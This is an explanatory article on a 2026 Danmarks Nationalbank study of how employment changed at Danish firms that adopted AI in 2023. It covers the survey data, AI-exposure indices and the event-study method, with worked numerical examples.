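# AI adoption and employment in Danish firms: the Danmarks Nationalbank study of September 2026

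## What is this study, and what does a reader need to know first?

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026) is a study of how employment changed in Danish firms after they began using artificial intelligence (AI). Its authors are Simone Maria Bonin, Saman Darougheh and Andreas Kuchler, economists at Danmarks Nationalbank, Denmark's central bank. The bank published it on 16 September 2026 as Working Paper No. 223. The bank's working papers often present research still in progress, and they give their authors' views, which may differ from the bank's. On the same day the bank issued its own analysis, which Darougheh and Kuchler wrote with two colleagues, and presented it in a podcast, Nationalbanken's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026). The three economists had presented an earlier version of the working paper, with somewhat different estimates, at a Bank of England conference in June 2026, in slides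 titled *Prompting Change* (2026).

Bonin and colleagues studied how firms change their employment after they adopt AI. They followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and compared these "2023 adopters" with firms in the same detailed industry that reported no AI use, the "comparison firms". By late 2025, the 2023 adopters' employment relative to the comparison firms was about 11% below its pre-2023 path. The whole gap came from reduced hiring at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents. Wages did not respond, and total employment in Denmark shows little effect so far. They do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm's AI use and its staffing may both follow from one overall strategy.

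### Why AI could raise or lower a firm's employment

Forecasts of what AI will do to jobs differ widely. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a study of AI chatbots in Danish workplaces, cites two from 2025. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade.

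In economic theory, automation can either raise or lower employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo set out a task-based account in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019, in which a job is a set of tasks and a new technology can take over some of them. The firm then needs fewer workers for each unit it produces (the displacement effect). Its costs also fall, so it can lower its prices and sell more, which can increase its need for workers (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). For AI, Humlum and Vestergaard describe new tasks such as checking chatbot output and writing rules for chatbot use.

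An invented example shows how displacement and extra sales can cancel out. An accounting office has 20 employees, who prepare 1,000 sets of accounts a year. AI takes over a fifth of the work on each set, so 16 employees can now prepare the same 1,000. If wages are the office's only cost and the AI costs almost nothing, each set becomes 20% cheaper to produce. The office passes the whole saving on to its clients, and the lower price brings in 25% more business. It now has 1,250 sets to prepare, which takes 20 employees at the new pace.

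If the lower price had brought in only 10% more business, the office would have needed 17.6 employees; with 50% more, it would have needed 24. So the result depends on how strongly customers respond, which nobody can infer from the AI's abilities. The owner may also keep the saving as profit, in which case sales do not grow. Or the new clients may have come from a rival office, which then needs fewer employees. This matters when comparing firms within one industry, because an adopter may gain jobs at its rivals' expense.

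Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their article to stronger displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. That history is a limited guide to the effects of AI, because earlier automation mostly took over routine tasks, whereas AI also affects office work that requires a long education. Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, said on the day the study came out that a long-run decline in employment was possible but that AI could also give rise to new businesses and jobs, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

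### Full-time equivalents, log points, hires and separations

Bonin and colleagues measure employment in full-time equivalents (FTEs), a unit in which two half-time workers count as one full-time worker. FTEs can therefore fall because employees work shorter hours or because firms employ fewer people.

Some of the paper's results are in log points. A log point is a difference of 0.01 in natural logarithms. If a firm has *E* FTEs and its earlier path would have led to *T*, its distance from that path in log points is 100 × (ln *E* − ln *T*). Economists like this unit because a fall and the rise that reverses it have the same size. In the accounting office, going from 20 employees to 16 is a fall of 20%, and going back to 20 is a rise of 25%, but each change is about 22 log points.

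A log point is close to one per cent for small changes, but for larger falls the percentage is noticeably smaller than the number of log points. A shortfall of *x* log points is a proportional shortfall of 1 − e^(−*x*/100). The table applies this formula to a firm that would have reached 50 FTEs on its earlier path.

| Log points below the path | Per cent below the path | FTEs, where the path led to 50 |
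|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 47.6 |
| 16 | 14.8% | 42.6 |
| 28 | 24.4% | 37.8 |

The paper's estimate is 16 log points for adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees and 28 log points for workers who had been with an adopting firm for less than two years.

A firm's workforce changes through hires and separations. A separation is any departure, whether the worker resigns, retires or loses the job. A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people than leave. For example, if ten people leave a firm of 50 in an ordinary year, the firm stays at 50 by hiring ten replacements. If it hires only six, it shrinks by 8% to 46, even though the same ten people would have left anyway. The four people it would otherwise have hired lose out, but layoff counts don't include them, and they may never learn that the jobs would have existed.

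### What makes an occupation "AI-exposed"

Many studies of AI and work, including this one, sort occupations by how exposed they are to AI. An occupation is AI-exposed if a published index rates its tasks as overlapping strongly with what AI can do. Bonin and colleagues check their adoption data against an index by Ed Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, and find that the adopting firms employ more people in occupations that rank high on it.

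Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, explain how they build such an index. They start from ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling, and from 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. The abilities come from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes more than 800 occupations. Survey respondents recruited online rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, *A*. O\*NET also records how prevalent (*L*) and how important (*I*) each ability is in each occupation, and the occupation's score is the average of *A* over all 52 abilities with *L* × *I* as the weight:

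exposure of an occupation = Σ(*A* × *L* × *I*) / Σ(*L* × *I*)

Suppose there are only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 1 (the numbers are again invented). If comprehension has a weight of 4 in a clerk's job and steadiness a weight of 1, the clerk's score is (6 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 5. A bricklayer's job has the opposite weights, so the bricklayer's score is (6 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.

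After ChatGPT appeared, Felten and colleagues recalculated the index to count only one AI application, language modelling. Telemarketers and university teachers of literature, languages and history replaced genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries at the top of the ranking, but the two versions had a correlation of 0.979 across all occupations. Well-paid occupations tended to score higher.

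AI may either help or replace a worker whose job has a high score, and Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" to leave both possibilities open. In their example of telemarketing, software could listen to a call and give the human seller useful prompts, or it could make the call instead.

Another common type of index uses tasks instead of abilities, and is based on a judgement of whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes at the same quality. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), which uses the Felten index as its main measure, points out that this approach assumes something about substitution that the Felten index does not. The choice between ability-based and language-model-based measures may affect the broad ranking of occupations less than one would expect, since *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the Felten index and a measure of exposure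 to large language models.

It matters more for how many workers count as exposed. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven AI models rate nearly 19,000 combinations of occupation and task, and then varied how they turned the ratings into an index. The results depended heavily on how much credit the index gave to tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software or deeper integration into a firm's systems. The best-known task index, from 2023, gives such tasks half credit. After adjustment to observed use of the AI model Claude, the new index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index when it gave these tasks half credit, and more when it gave them none. No data can determine the right amount of credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi also warn against reading exposure as displacement, as actual use of AI or as a forecast of wages.

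This is less of a problem for the Danish study than for research that relies on exposure alone. Bonin and colleagues know from a survey which firms used AI, and they use the index mainly to examine which jobs within those firms changed most. For that purpose, the ranking of occupations is what counts. However, O\*NET describes American jobs, and a Danish job with the same title may involve somewhat different work.

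### Why Denmark

Denmark's "flexicurity" system combines flexible rules for hiring and firing with a generous safety net and policies that help the unemployed back into work, according to SGI's *To what extent do existing labor market institutions support or hinder*, part of an international assessment of governance. Many people start and leave jobs each year, and spells of unemployment are generally short. Humlum and Vestergaard put the cost of hiring and firing at about the American level. In a November 2026 Bloomberg interview, reported in ynet's *מפטרת בלי בעיה* (2026), Krogstrup said that Danes are used to changing jobs, which should help firms adapt their staff to AI and help workers whose jobs disappear to find new ones.

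Where dismissal is expensive, a firm that needs fewer people has little choice but to stop hiring and wait for staff to leave. Danish firms could have dismissed staff at fairly low cost, yet the 2023 adopters adjusted through hiring. High turnover is a plausible reason, since a firm that loses many people every year can shrink quickly by leaving some posts empty. Lax firing rules also make a steep fall in employment likely when demand drops, according to IZA World of Labor, a reference work on labour economics. Danish firms respond quickly to a loss of orders as well as to a new technology, so a fall in employment at firms that use AI does not by itself show that AI was the cause.

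Danish firms also took up AI early. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Denmark's Labor Market* (Renault, 2025), a background paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that Denmark ranked second of 174 countries on the IMF's index of preparedness for AI. About a quarter of Danish companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2024, the highest share in Europe and almost double the 2023 share. In 2025 the share was 42%, against an EU average of 20%, according to ynet, and in September 2026 Nationalbanken put it at 59%. Renault also estimates that over 60% of Danish workers are in jobs with high exposure to AI, about nine percentage points more than in non-Nordic European countries. "High" here means above the median occupation on the Felten index, so the figure shows that Denmark has many office and professional jobs, but it doesn't measure how much of their work AI could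 do.

The last advantage is the quality of the records. Denmark's matched employer–employee register links every wage payment to a worker and a firm. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, it covers earnings, hours, occupation and industry for every job in the country, month by month since 2008. The tax authorities compile the data, and Statistics Denmark, the national statistical office, harmonises them. Researchers can therefore see when a firm hired someone, for what kind of work and for how many hours, without asking the firm. However, the register does not record whether the firm uses AI.

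## How do the authors know which firms adopted AI, and when?

The information on AI use comes from a questionnaire about information technology that Statistics Denmark has sent to firms every year since 1998. According to Statistics Denmark's *ICT Use in Enterprises*, the survey covers private firms with at least ten full-time employees in manufacturing and utilities, construction, trade and transport, hotels and restaurants, IT and media, and business services. It excludes farming, mining, banking, insurance and the public sector.

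Statistics Denmark draws its sample by industry and size, and includes every firm with at least 100 employees. Its *ICT usage in enterprises* puts the 2026 sample at 4,152 firms, of which 4,010 answered. Participation is compulsory, and *AI i danske virksomheder 2024* (2025), a report by the Danish government's digitisation agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, gives a response rate of 98% for 2024. Since almost every firm answers, the results can hardly be distorted by firms keen on AI being more likely to reply, as they may be in voluntary surveys.

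Statistics Denmark asks firms whether they use any of the AI technologies on a list, and a firm that uses at least one counts as an AI user. In 2024 the list had seven entries: analysing text, converting speech, producing text or speech, recognising images, machine learning, automating workflows and steering autonomous machines. Statistics Denmark added an eighth in 2025, generating images, video or sound.

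### Dating first use to 2023

One round of the survey shows which firms use AI but not how long they have used it. To date a firm's first use, the authors need answers from consecutive years, the first saying that the firm doesn't use AI and the second that it does. Bonin and colleagues explain that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, dropped its AI questions in 2022, while Statistics Denmark voluntarily kept asking them. Elsewhere in Europe, a firm that reported using AI in 2023 but not in 2021 may have started at any time in between. For a Danish firm, the 2022 answer shows whether it was already using AI by then.

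Bonin and colleagues could not extend their series back before 2022 because, they say, the framing of the question changed. In 2021, 24% of firms reported using AI, up from 6% in 2019 and 11% in 2020, according to *It-anvendelse i virksomheder 2021* (2021) by Danmarks Statistik (Statistics Denmark). By 2023 the share had fallen to 15%. It is unlikely that more than a third of AI users gave the technology up just as it was improving. The published figures suggest that the change in framing affected answers about workflow automation. In 2021, 71% of AI users, or 17% of all firms, said that they automated workflows, for example with software robots. In 2023 only 7% of all firms did. Many firms had probably counted ordinary software that moves data between systems as AI in 2021.

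To date a firm's first use of AI, the authors also need its answers from both years. Large firms are always in the sample, but some of the smaller ones change from year to year. About 78% of the 2026 sample had also been in the 2025 sample, and the share must be lower among smaller firms because the 78% includes the large ones. The authors can therefore date first use for only some of the smaller firms, the group in which they found the gap.

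The year of first use is also inexact, and an annual survey cannot give the month. The answers refer to January, although in 2024 firms submitted them between mid-January and late July. A firm that answered no in early 2022 and yes in early 2023 may have started before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In the June slides, Bonin and colleagues list only the 2023, 2024 and 2025 waves and give an adopter's status "as per Jan. 2024", which suggests that the firm started during 2023. The two versions of the study may therefore follow somewhat different groups of firms.

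Far more firms have adopted AI since then, but Bonin and colleagues study the early adopters for two reasons. Employment adjusts slowly, so it would hardly have responded yet at a firm that started using AI in 2025. AI was also so widespread by 2025 that the firms still without it were no longer a credible comparison group. In information and communication, 79% of firms used AI that year, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Faktaark* (2025), a factsheet with results from the same survey. The firms that didn't are probably unusual in other ways too.

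### The linked sample

Bonin and colleagues link each surveyed firm to the employer–employee register. In the June version, the monthly data ran from 2018 to 2025. The firms' accounts added background information, such as investment and exports, but only up to 2024.

According to the June slides, the linked sample has 4,468 firms and 746,802 workers. Denmark as a whole has 45,445 firms with ten or more employees and about 2.4 million workers. The sample includes about one firm in ten but almost a third of the workers, because the survey includes every large firm within its scope.

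| | Linked sample | All firms with ten or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 59.5 | 49.9 |
| Average age of the firm | 21.7 years | 20.1 years |
| Firms that export | 54% | 35% |
| Average age of workers | 39.7 years | 41.3 years |
| Women | 36% | 50% |
| Workers with only basic education | 18% | 14% |
| Workers with short higher education | 18% | 26% |
| Workers with long higher education | 12% | 15% |

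Dividing workers by firms gives 167 workers per firm in the linked sample, far more than the 59.5 in the table. Bonin and colleagues probably weighted the sample averages so that small firms count in proportion to their number in the economy, as they did in their main estimates.

Even so, the sample contains more exporters, fewer women and fewer people with higher education, probably because the survey leaves out hospitals, schools and care work. The survey covers a much smaller part of the economy than one would assume from the figure of 45,445 firms. Danmarks Statistik's *It-anvendelse i virksomheder 2023* (2023) reports that 15% of firms, or 2,750, used AI in 2023, so the surveyed industries had about 18,000 firms in all. The study's results apply to these private, non-financial firms and are weak evidence about banks or municipalities.

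### From 15% to 59% in three years

*It-anvendelse i virksomheder* (Danmarks Statistik, 2025) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 28% in 2024. For 2025, Bonin and colleagues give 43%, compared with the official 42%. *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026) reports 59% for 2026.

The digitisation agency's factsheet gives 12% for 2023 instead of 15%, although its figures for the two later years match. The factsheet covers the same industries, minimum firm size and 4,557 firms, so coverage does not explain the difference. Its 2023 shares for the seven technologies are also identical to those from Statistics Denmark. Only the totals are lower, for example 34% instead of 44% in information and communication.

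Kemifokus' *Danske virksomheder er flittige brugere af AI*, a trade-press article, gives 12% as the 2023 share among firms with 10–49 employees, but the factsheet gives 10% for that group, so the 12% probably doesn't come from confusing small firms with all firms. The agency may have combined the seven answers differently, for instance by counting firms that skipped a question as non-users, which would lower the totals but not the figures for individual technologies. The agency's own report from March 2025 gives 15.2%, so 15% is the better figure.

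The growth came mostly from text. The table gives the share of all firms that used each type of AI.

| Type of AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing text or speech | 5% | 18% | 31% |
| Analysing text | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| Generating images, video or sound | not asked | not asked | 18% |
| Converting speech | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Automating workflows | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| Machine learning | 7% | 11% | 13% |
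| Recognising images | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| Autonomous machines | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The most common uses of AI also changed. In 2023, AI users most often named accounting and financial management (38%), followed by IT security (34%) and marketing and sales (24%). In 2024, marketing and sales came first with 34%. That year, 54% of AI users had bought ready-to-use standard software, and 24% had systems that their own employees had developed.

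### Which firms adopt

Bonin and colleagues find that larger firms, firms with more educated employees and firms in AI-exposed industries are more likely to adopt AI. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, studied the same question with a different survey, which Statistics Denmark conducted in summer 2023 and autumn 2024 among private firms with at least five employees. Less than a quarter of the firms replied each time, and the economists weighted the answers to correct for the low response rate. They took most of the firms' characteristics from registers for 2022, before the adoption they wanted to explain.

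The authors distinguish generative AI from what they call core AI, which covers machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition. Firms with many university graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were more likely to use core AI, while generative AI was more common where the graduates came from other fields. Firms that used core AI had 63 employees on average, compared with 25 at firms that didn't. They also had a larger share of staff with at least a bachelor's degree (47%, compared with 28%).

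In the 2023 wave, machine learning and workflow automation were still more common than text production, so some of the 2023 adopters probably began with a technical project rather than a chatbot. Many of the firms that adopted AI in 2024 and 2025 took up text tools, and they may employ a different mix of people. Employment findings for the 2023 adopters may therefore not apply to these later adopters.

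Firms without AI also differ from adopters in expertise. Of the firms that were considering AI in 2024 but not yet using it, 65% told Statistics Denmark that they lacked relevant knowledge and experience, and only about a fifth named cost. A firm with less expertise may grow more slowly or more quickly for reasons unrelated to AI, so Bonin and colleagues compare each firm with its own past.

### Checks on the answers

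The person who fills in the questionnaire may not know what colleagues use, or may want the firm to look modern. Bonin and colleagues offer some evidence that the answers are still meaningful. A firm that reports AI in one wave usually reports it again in the next, which would not happen if respondents were guessing at random. Adopters also have more staff in jobs that rank high on the Felten index. And about half of adopters report that AI has not yet been profitable, which a firm that only wanted to look modern would be unlikely to report.

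The profitability answers are the most persuasive, and they fit with other results from the survey. In 2024, 70% of AI users told Statistics Denmark that AI had made their workflows more efficient, but only a third reported higher earnings. The fit with the Felten index is weaker evidence, because managers in office-based firms would produce the same pattern if they merely assumed that somebody there was using AI. The fit also depends on which index is used. Pulito and colleagues compared several indices with actual adoption and found that those based on expert assessments of AI's capabilities, including an earlier Felten index, matched it better than one derived from patents and one focused on large language models.

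Pulito and colleagues also had answers from a separate Statistics Denmark survey of workers. The workers' reports of AI use at work, which came mostly from managers and professionals, closely matched those of the firms. This supports the firms' answers, because the workers had no part in giving them.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A firm that has reorganised its customer service around AI and a firm that uses one transcription program both answer yes when asked whether they use AI. Erhvervsfremmebestyrelsen (2026), Denmark's national board for business promotion, reports how 4,128 small and medium-sized firms had used AI over the previous six months. About 44% had worked with it, but only 10% had introduced it systematically, and 2% had developed their own solutions. In the study by Pulito and colleagues, about half of the firms using core AI used only one of the four technologies. The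 average gap in employment therefore covers both firms that may have changed a great deal and firms where AI was marginal.

A firm that answers no may still have staff who use AI, so some of the comparison firms in the central bank's study probably had AI users too. In the autumn 2024 survey that Pulito and colleagues used, about half of firms reported generative AI, whereas the compulsory survey found 28% using AI of any kind that year. The two surveys differ in timing, in the firms they cover and in how many firms replied, but Pulito and colleagues suggest that the higher figure may also include employees who use public tools such as ChatGPT on their own. Another 23% of their respondents did not know whether their firm used core AI, and the economists counted these firms as non-adopters.

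Suppose, for illustration, that AI lowers employment by 10% wherever people use it, and that one in five comparison firms has unreported users. Employment at the comparison firms then falls by 2% on average, and the measured gap is 8% instead of 10%. If AI does reduce employment, hidden use makes the measured gap smaller than the true effect. Hidden use could exaggerate the gap only if the firms that failed to report it were also growing unusually fast.

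### Annual accounts and monthly records

Most studies of AI adoption measure employment with annual balance-sheet data. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis on such data for the same firms, the confidence bands ran from about −8% to +5%, so the annual data were compatible with a substantial fall in employment, no change or a moderate rise. The bands include the 6% shortfall after two years but not the 11% shortfall in late 2025, although the authors describe them as wide enough to contain everything they report. If the accounts still ended in 2024, as they did in the June version, they could not have captured the later shortfall.

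One reason for the imprecision is that the authors estimate each firm's path before 2023 from 2021 and 2022 alone, which gives only two observations per firm in annual data. For example, a firm that counts its staff once a year might have 50 employees in 2021 and 51 in 2022. Extending that trend gives 53 in 2024. If one post had happened to be vacant on the day of the first count, the firm would have recorded 49, and the trend would give 55. A single vacancy thus changes the expected level by almost 4%, more than half of the shortfall that the authors are trying to detect. Monthly records provide 24 observations for the same two years, so one unusual month matters much less.

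Monthly records also show when the two groups of firms began to diverge and whether a firm is hiring less or losing more people, both of which an annual total can hide. A study that relies on annual accounts and finds no effect of AI may therefore have lacked the precision to detect one. But in the rerun, the accounts neither confirmed nor contradicted the Danish result, so it still depends on the wage register.

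## How is an adopting firm compared with the path it was on?

Comparing the monthly FTE numbers in the wage register between firms that use AI and firms that don't would reveal little about AI's effect on employment. In their June version, Bonin and colleagues found that, even within a single industry, firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more productive and to have more educated staff. Such firms would have had more staff than others in their industry in 2025 with or without AI.

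Comparing growth since 2023 solves only part of the problem. Suppose the adopters had been growing by 4% a year and the other firms by 2%. If AI then cut the adopters' growth to 2%, both groups would grow equally fast, and the comparison would show no effect. Employment grew in both groups, according to the June slides, so the question is whether the adopters grew less than expected from their own past growth.

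Comparing Denmark before and after ChatGPT would not work either, because AI reached most firms at the same moment and its effect would be mixed up with those of interest rates, energy prices and everything else that changed then. A simple comparison between industries is also ruled out, because industries that use a lot of AI face different shocks from industries that use little.

The study therefore compares each firm with its own past, which accounts for lasting differences in size and growth. It then compares the 2023 adopters with comparison firms in the same industry and month, which accounts for events that affect both. *Forecasted Treatment Effects* (2023), a paper on related methods, separates these two tasks in the same way. It forecasts each unit from that unit's own history and uses the control group only to correct for common shocks. More familiar methods also use the control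 group to adjust for initial differences between treated and control units.

### Fitting and extending each firm's trend

In the September version, Bonin and colleagues fit each firm's pre-trend to the logarithm of its employment in 2021 and 2022, so a straight line means growth at a constant percentage rate.

Many firms also have a seasonal pattern. A garden centre that takes on extra staff every spring would appear to be above its trend each May and below it each November. In the June version, the economists removed such patterns by giving every firm its own twelve constants, one for each calendar month.

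Fitting these constants and a straight line to the same 24 months gives a slope equal to the average of the firm's twelve year-on-year changes (January 2021 to January 2022, February 2021 to February 2022, and so on). A one-month vacancy therefore has a twelfth of the effect on the slope that it would have with an annual count.

The next step is to extend the line beyond December 2022. The departure from trend in any later month is the firm's actual log employment minus the value on the extended line. The fit must exclude data from after 2022, because a slowdown after adoption would flatten a line fitted to all the years up to 2025 and make the firm appear closer to its trend than it was. The method in *two stage differences in differences* (2024) follows the same rule, since its first stage uses only untreated observations and its second stage compares the residuals.

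Finally, the economists compare adopters' and comparison firms' departures from trend within cells, each of which is one detailed industry in one month. This keeps them from mistaking an industry's slump for an effect of AI. Suppose an economy has equally many IT consultancies and cleaning firms, and AI has no effect on employment. For reasons unrelated to AI, every IT consultancy falls 10 log points below its trend in 2024, while the cleaning firms stay on theirs. If 80% of the IT consultancies and 20% of the cleaning firms have adopted AI, adopters are on average 8 points below trend and the other firms 2 points below. This 6-point gap comes entirely from the IT slump, and comparing firms only within their own industry removes it.

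### Two firms in October 2025

In an invented example, an adopter has 50 FTEs in January 2023 and has been growing by 4 log points a year. By October 2025, 33 months later, its trend has risen by 11 log points, to about 56 FTEs. If the firm still has 50, it is 11 log points below trend, although it has not shrunk. A comparison firm in the same industry has 30 FTEs, had been growing by 2 log points a year, and has since grown slightly more slowly.

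| | Adopter | Comparison firm |
|---|---|---|
| FTEs in January 2023 | 50 | 30 |
| Growth before 2023, per year | 4 log points | 2 log points |
| FTEs on the extended trend, October 2025 | 55.8 | 31.7 |
| Actual FTEs, October 2025 | 50 | 30.8 |
| Departure from trend | −11 log points | −3 log points |

The gap is the adopter's departure from its trend minus the comparison firm's departure from its own. The adopter is 11 log points below trend and the comparison firm is 3 below, so the gap is −11 − (−3) = −8 log points. The gap would also be −8 if the adopter were exactly on its trend and the comparison firm were 8 points above its own.

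The 11% in the main results for late 2025 is likewise how much further adopters had fallen behind their trends than the comparison firms had. It does not measure the adopters' own shortfall from trend or the share of staff they had lost. Bonin and colleagues write that adopters fell behind "significantly more than non-adopters do", which suggests that both groups ended up below trend. That would not be surprising, because 2021 and 2022 were years of recovery from the pandemic and few firms could keep growing at that pace.

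The 11% refers to the level of employment, but the working paper's cover summary less precisely describes a reduction in "employment growth by 11 per cent". Read literally, that would be a much smaller change. If the growth of the adopter in the example fell by 11%, from 4 to about 3.6 log points a year, its employment would be only 1.2 log points below its trend by October 2025.

Most of the gap in the example comes from the extended trends. Since January 2023 the adopter has not grown and the comparison firm has grown by 2.5 log points, so a plain comparison of growth gives a gap of 2.5. The other 5.5 points arise because the adopter had been growing by 2 points a year more than the comparison firm, and the trends are extended for 2.75 years. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) describes both calculations as versions of one two-stage procedure. The first stage predicts each group's later outcomes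 from its earlier ones, and the second corrects the prediction for the treated group by the error in the prediction for the comparison group. The plain comparison predicts that each firm will stay at its old level, while the Danish study predicts that it will keep its old growth rate. Whether firms would have kept growing at that rate is therefore central to any claim about cause.

### The equation

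To do this for thousands of firms at once, Bonin and colleagues estimate an event study, a regression that gives the difference between two groups separately for each month. In the June version, the equation is

*Ỹ*(f,t) = δ(industry) + δ(size) + μ(t) + Σ β(τ) × AI(f) × 1[t = τ] + ε(f,t)

where the sum runs over every month τ except January 2023.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Ỹ*(f,t) | Departure from trend of firm f in month t: its log FTEs minus its own seasonal pattern and its own linear trend from before 2023 |
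| δ(industry), δ(size) | One constant for each six-digit industry, the finest level of the Danish classification, and one for each size group |
| μ(t) | The part of the departure that all firms have in common in month t |
| AI(f) | 1 for a 2023 adopter, 0 for a comparison firm |
| 1[t = τ] | 1 if the observation comes from month τ, otherwise 0 |
| β(τ) | The gap in month τ |
| ε(f,t) | Everything else that affected the firm's employment that month |

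For a comparison firm, AI(f) is 0, so the whole sum is 0. For an adopter in October 2025, only β(October 2025) remains. This coefficient measures how much further adopters were from their trends that month than comparison firms, after allowing for industry and size. With only the two firms from the example, it would be −0.08. January 2023 is left out of the sum because it is the base month, so its gap is set to zero and all other gaps are measured from there.

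The economists cluster the standard errors by firm. A firm that is short of staff in March is usually still short in April, so 36 monthly records from one firm contain much less information than records from 36 separate firms would. Clustering accounts for this by treating the firm, not the month, as the independent unit. It also accounts for chance errors in the trends, since a trend line that is slightly too steep for one firm makes all of that firm's later departures from trend too negative.

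A firm that closes has zero employees, and zero has no logarithm, so the firm drops out of the regression unless the economists treat it separately. If comparison firms closed more often than adopters, the survivors would make employment in the comparison group look too strong and the gap would be too large, whereas more closures among adopters would make it too small.

The June version applies the same equation to hourly wages and to quarterly hires and separations. Bonin and colleagues point out that the equation is poorly suited to finding an effect on wages. If AI lowers the market wage for translators, for example, firms without AI can also pay translators less. Wages then fall at both adopting and non-adopting firms, and the gap between them stays at zero. So the absence of a wage gap doesn't show that AI has left wages unchanged.

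### What the months before 2023 can show

An event study also gives coefficients for the months before the event. *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models* (Miller 2023) describes these as a type of placebo test. AI cannot have affected a firm's employment before the firm started using it, so a gap between the groups in those months would point to some other difference between them. In both versions of the Danish study, the coefficients before 2023 are close to zero, and the June slides conclude that the two groups had parallel trends after controls were included.

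This test is easier to pass here than in an ordinary event study. Departures from a fitted straight line always average zero and have no trend over the period of the fit. If that holds for each firm, it also holds for the average adopter and the average comparison firm. The coefficients for 2021 and 2022 could therefore show a temporary difference between the groups, such as a bad half-year for adopters, but not whether adopters had been growing faster or slower, because the procedure has already removed any such difference.

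Roth (2024) notes that economists generally find an event-study plot more convincing if the coefficients jump or bend close to the event, since a steady drift between the groups cannot explain such a pattern. In the September version, the gap opens in 2023 and then widens roughly in a straight line, so it bends at the right time. But the fitting period also ends then, so if adopters had an unusually good 2021 and 2022, they would begin to fall behind their lines in January 2023 with or without AI.

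### How much each firm counts

Any average over firms depends on how they are weighted. Once the economists have turned each firm's history into departures from its trend, they can change the weights without altering the trends. Lee and Wooldridge (2023), in *A Simple Transformation Approach to Difference-in-Differences Estimation for Panel Data*, recommend transforming each unit's time series first, then applying whichever estimator suits the problem, such as regression or matching. The June version reports results with three sets of weights.

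The main estimates use survey weights to make the sample representative of the population of firms. If Statistics Denmark surveys one in eight firms of a certain size, each surveyed firm counts eight times. Most firms are small, so small firms dominate the result, and the gap describes the average firm, not the average job. For example, nine adopters might have trends that lead to 20 FTEs each, and a tenth might have a trend that leads to 500. If the nine are 12% below trend and the tenth is on trend, the average adopter is 10.8% below trend, but only about 22 of the 680 expected jobs, or 3%, are missing.

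The second set, employment weights, counts each firm in proportion to its FTEs. The June slides report the same qualitative pattern with these weights as with survey weights. The gap is probably smaller, though, because large adopters stayed on their trends in the September version.

The third set comes from entropy balancing, a method that Jens Hainmueller published in 2012. It leaves the adopters as they are and reweights the comparison firms until they resemble the adopters on average. The researcher chooses which characteristics have to match, and the method then finds the weights directly and achieves an exact match, as *A tutorial comparing different covariate balancing methods* (2020) explains. Usually many sets of weights would do this. Entropy balancing picks the set that stays closest to the starting weights, by minimising

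Σ *w* × ln(*w* / *q*)

where *w* is a firm's new weight and *q* its starting weight. The new weights have to add up to one.

Suppose the adopters have 60 FTEs on average, and there are four comparison firms, three with 20 FTEs and one with 100. The comparison firms' unweighted average is 40. It rises to 60 if the large firm gets a weight of one half and each small firm gets one sixth. Suppose also that the small firms are 4 log points below trend, the large one is 2 points above and the adopters are 10 points below. With equal weights, the comparison firms average 2.5 points below trend, so the gap between them and the adopters is 7.5 points. After reweighting, they average 1 point below trend and the gap is 9 points.

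The gap also grew in the June version, from about 8% with survey weights to about 14% with entropy balancing. If the adopters' weights stayed the same, the gap grew only because the comparison firms most like the adopters had done better, relative to their own trends, than the average comparison firm. This counts against the idea that adopters fell behind merely because large firms with high wages were doing badly.

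Bonin and colleagues balanced firms on their size, wage bill, hours and average hourly wage before 2023. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, show that the method works if either the outcome is linear in the balanced characteristics or the probability of treatment (here, AI adoption) follows a standard logistic model in them. Neither condition is enough if an important characteristic is missing. According to the June slides, productivity and education also predict adoption, but the balancing accounts for them only indirectly, for instance because educated employees earn more.

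Expected growth isn't on the list either. *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* (2026), which uses data on an American job-training programme, also balances the groups on each person's predicted change in outcome without the programme. For Danish firms, this would mean giving more weight to comparison firms whose 2022 characteristics predicted the same growth as the adopters' did.

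### From the June version to the September version

The two-year estimate fell from 8% in June to 6% in September. The September figure of 11% is larger because it refers to a later date than the two-year estimates do.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after two years | about 8% (about 14% with entropy balancing) | about 6% |
| Gap by late 2025 | not reported | about 11% |
| Survey rounds | 2023 to 2025 | from 2022 |
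| Period for the pre-trend | before 2023, in monthly data that start in 2018 | 2021–2022 |
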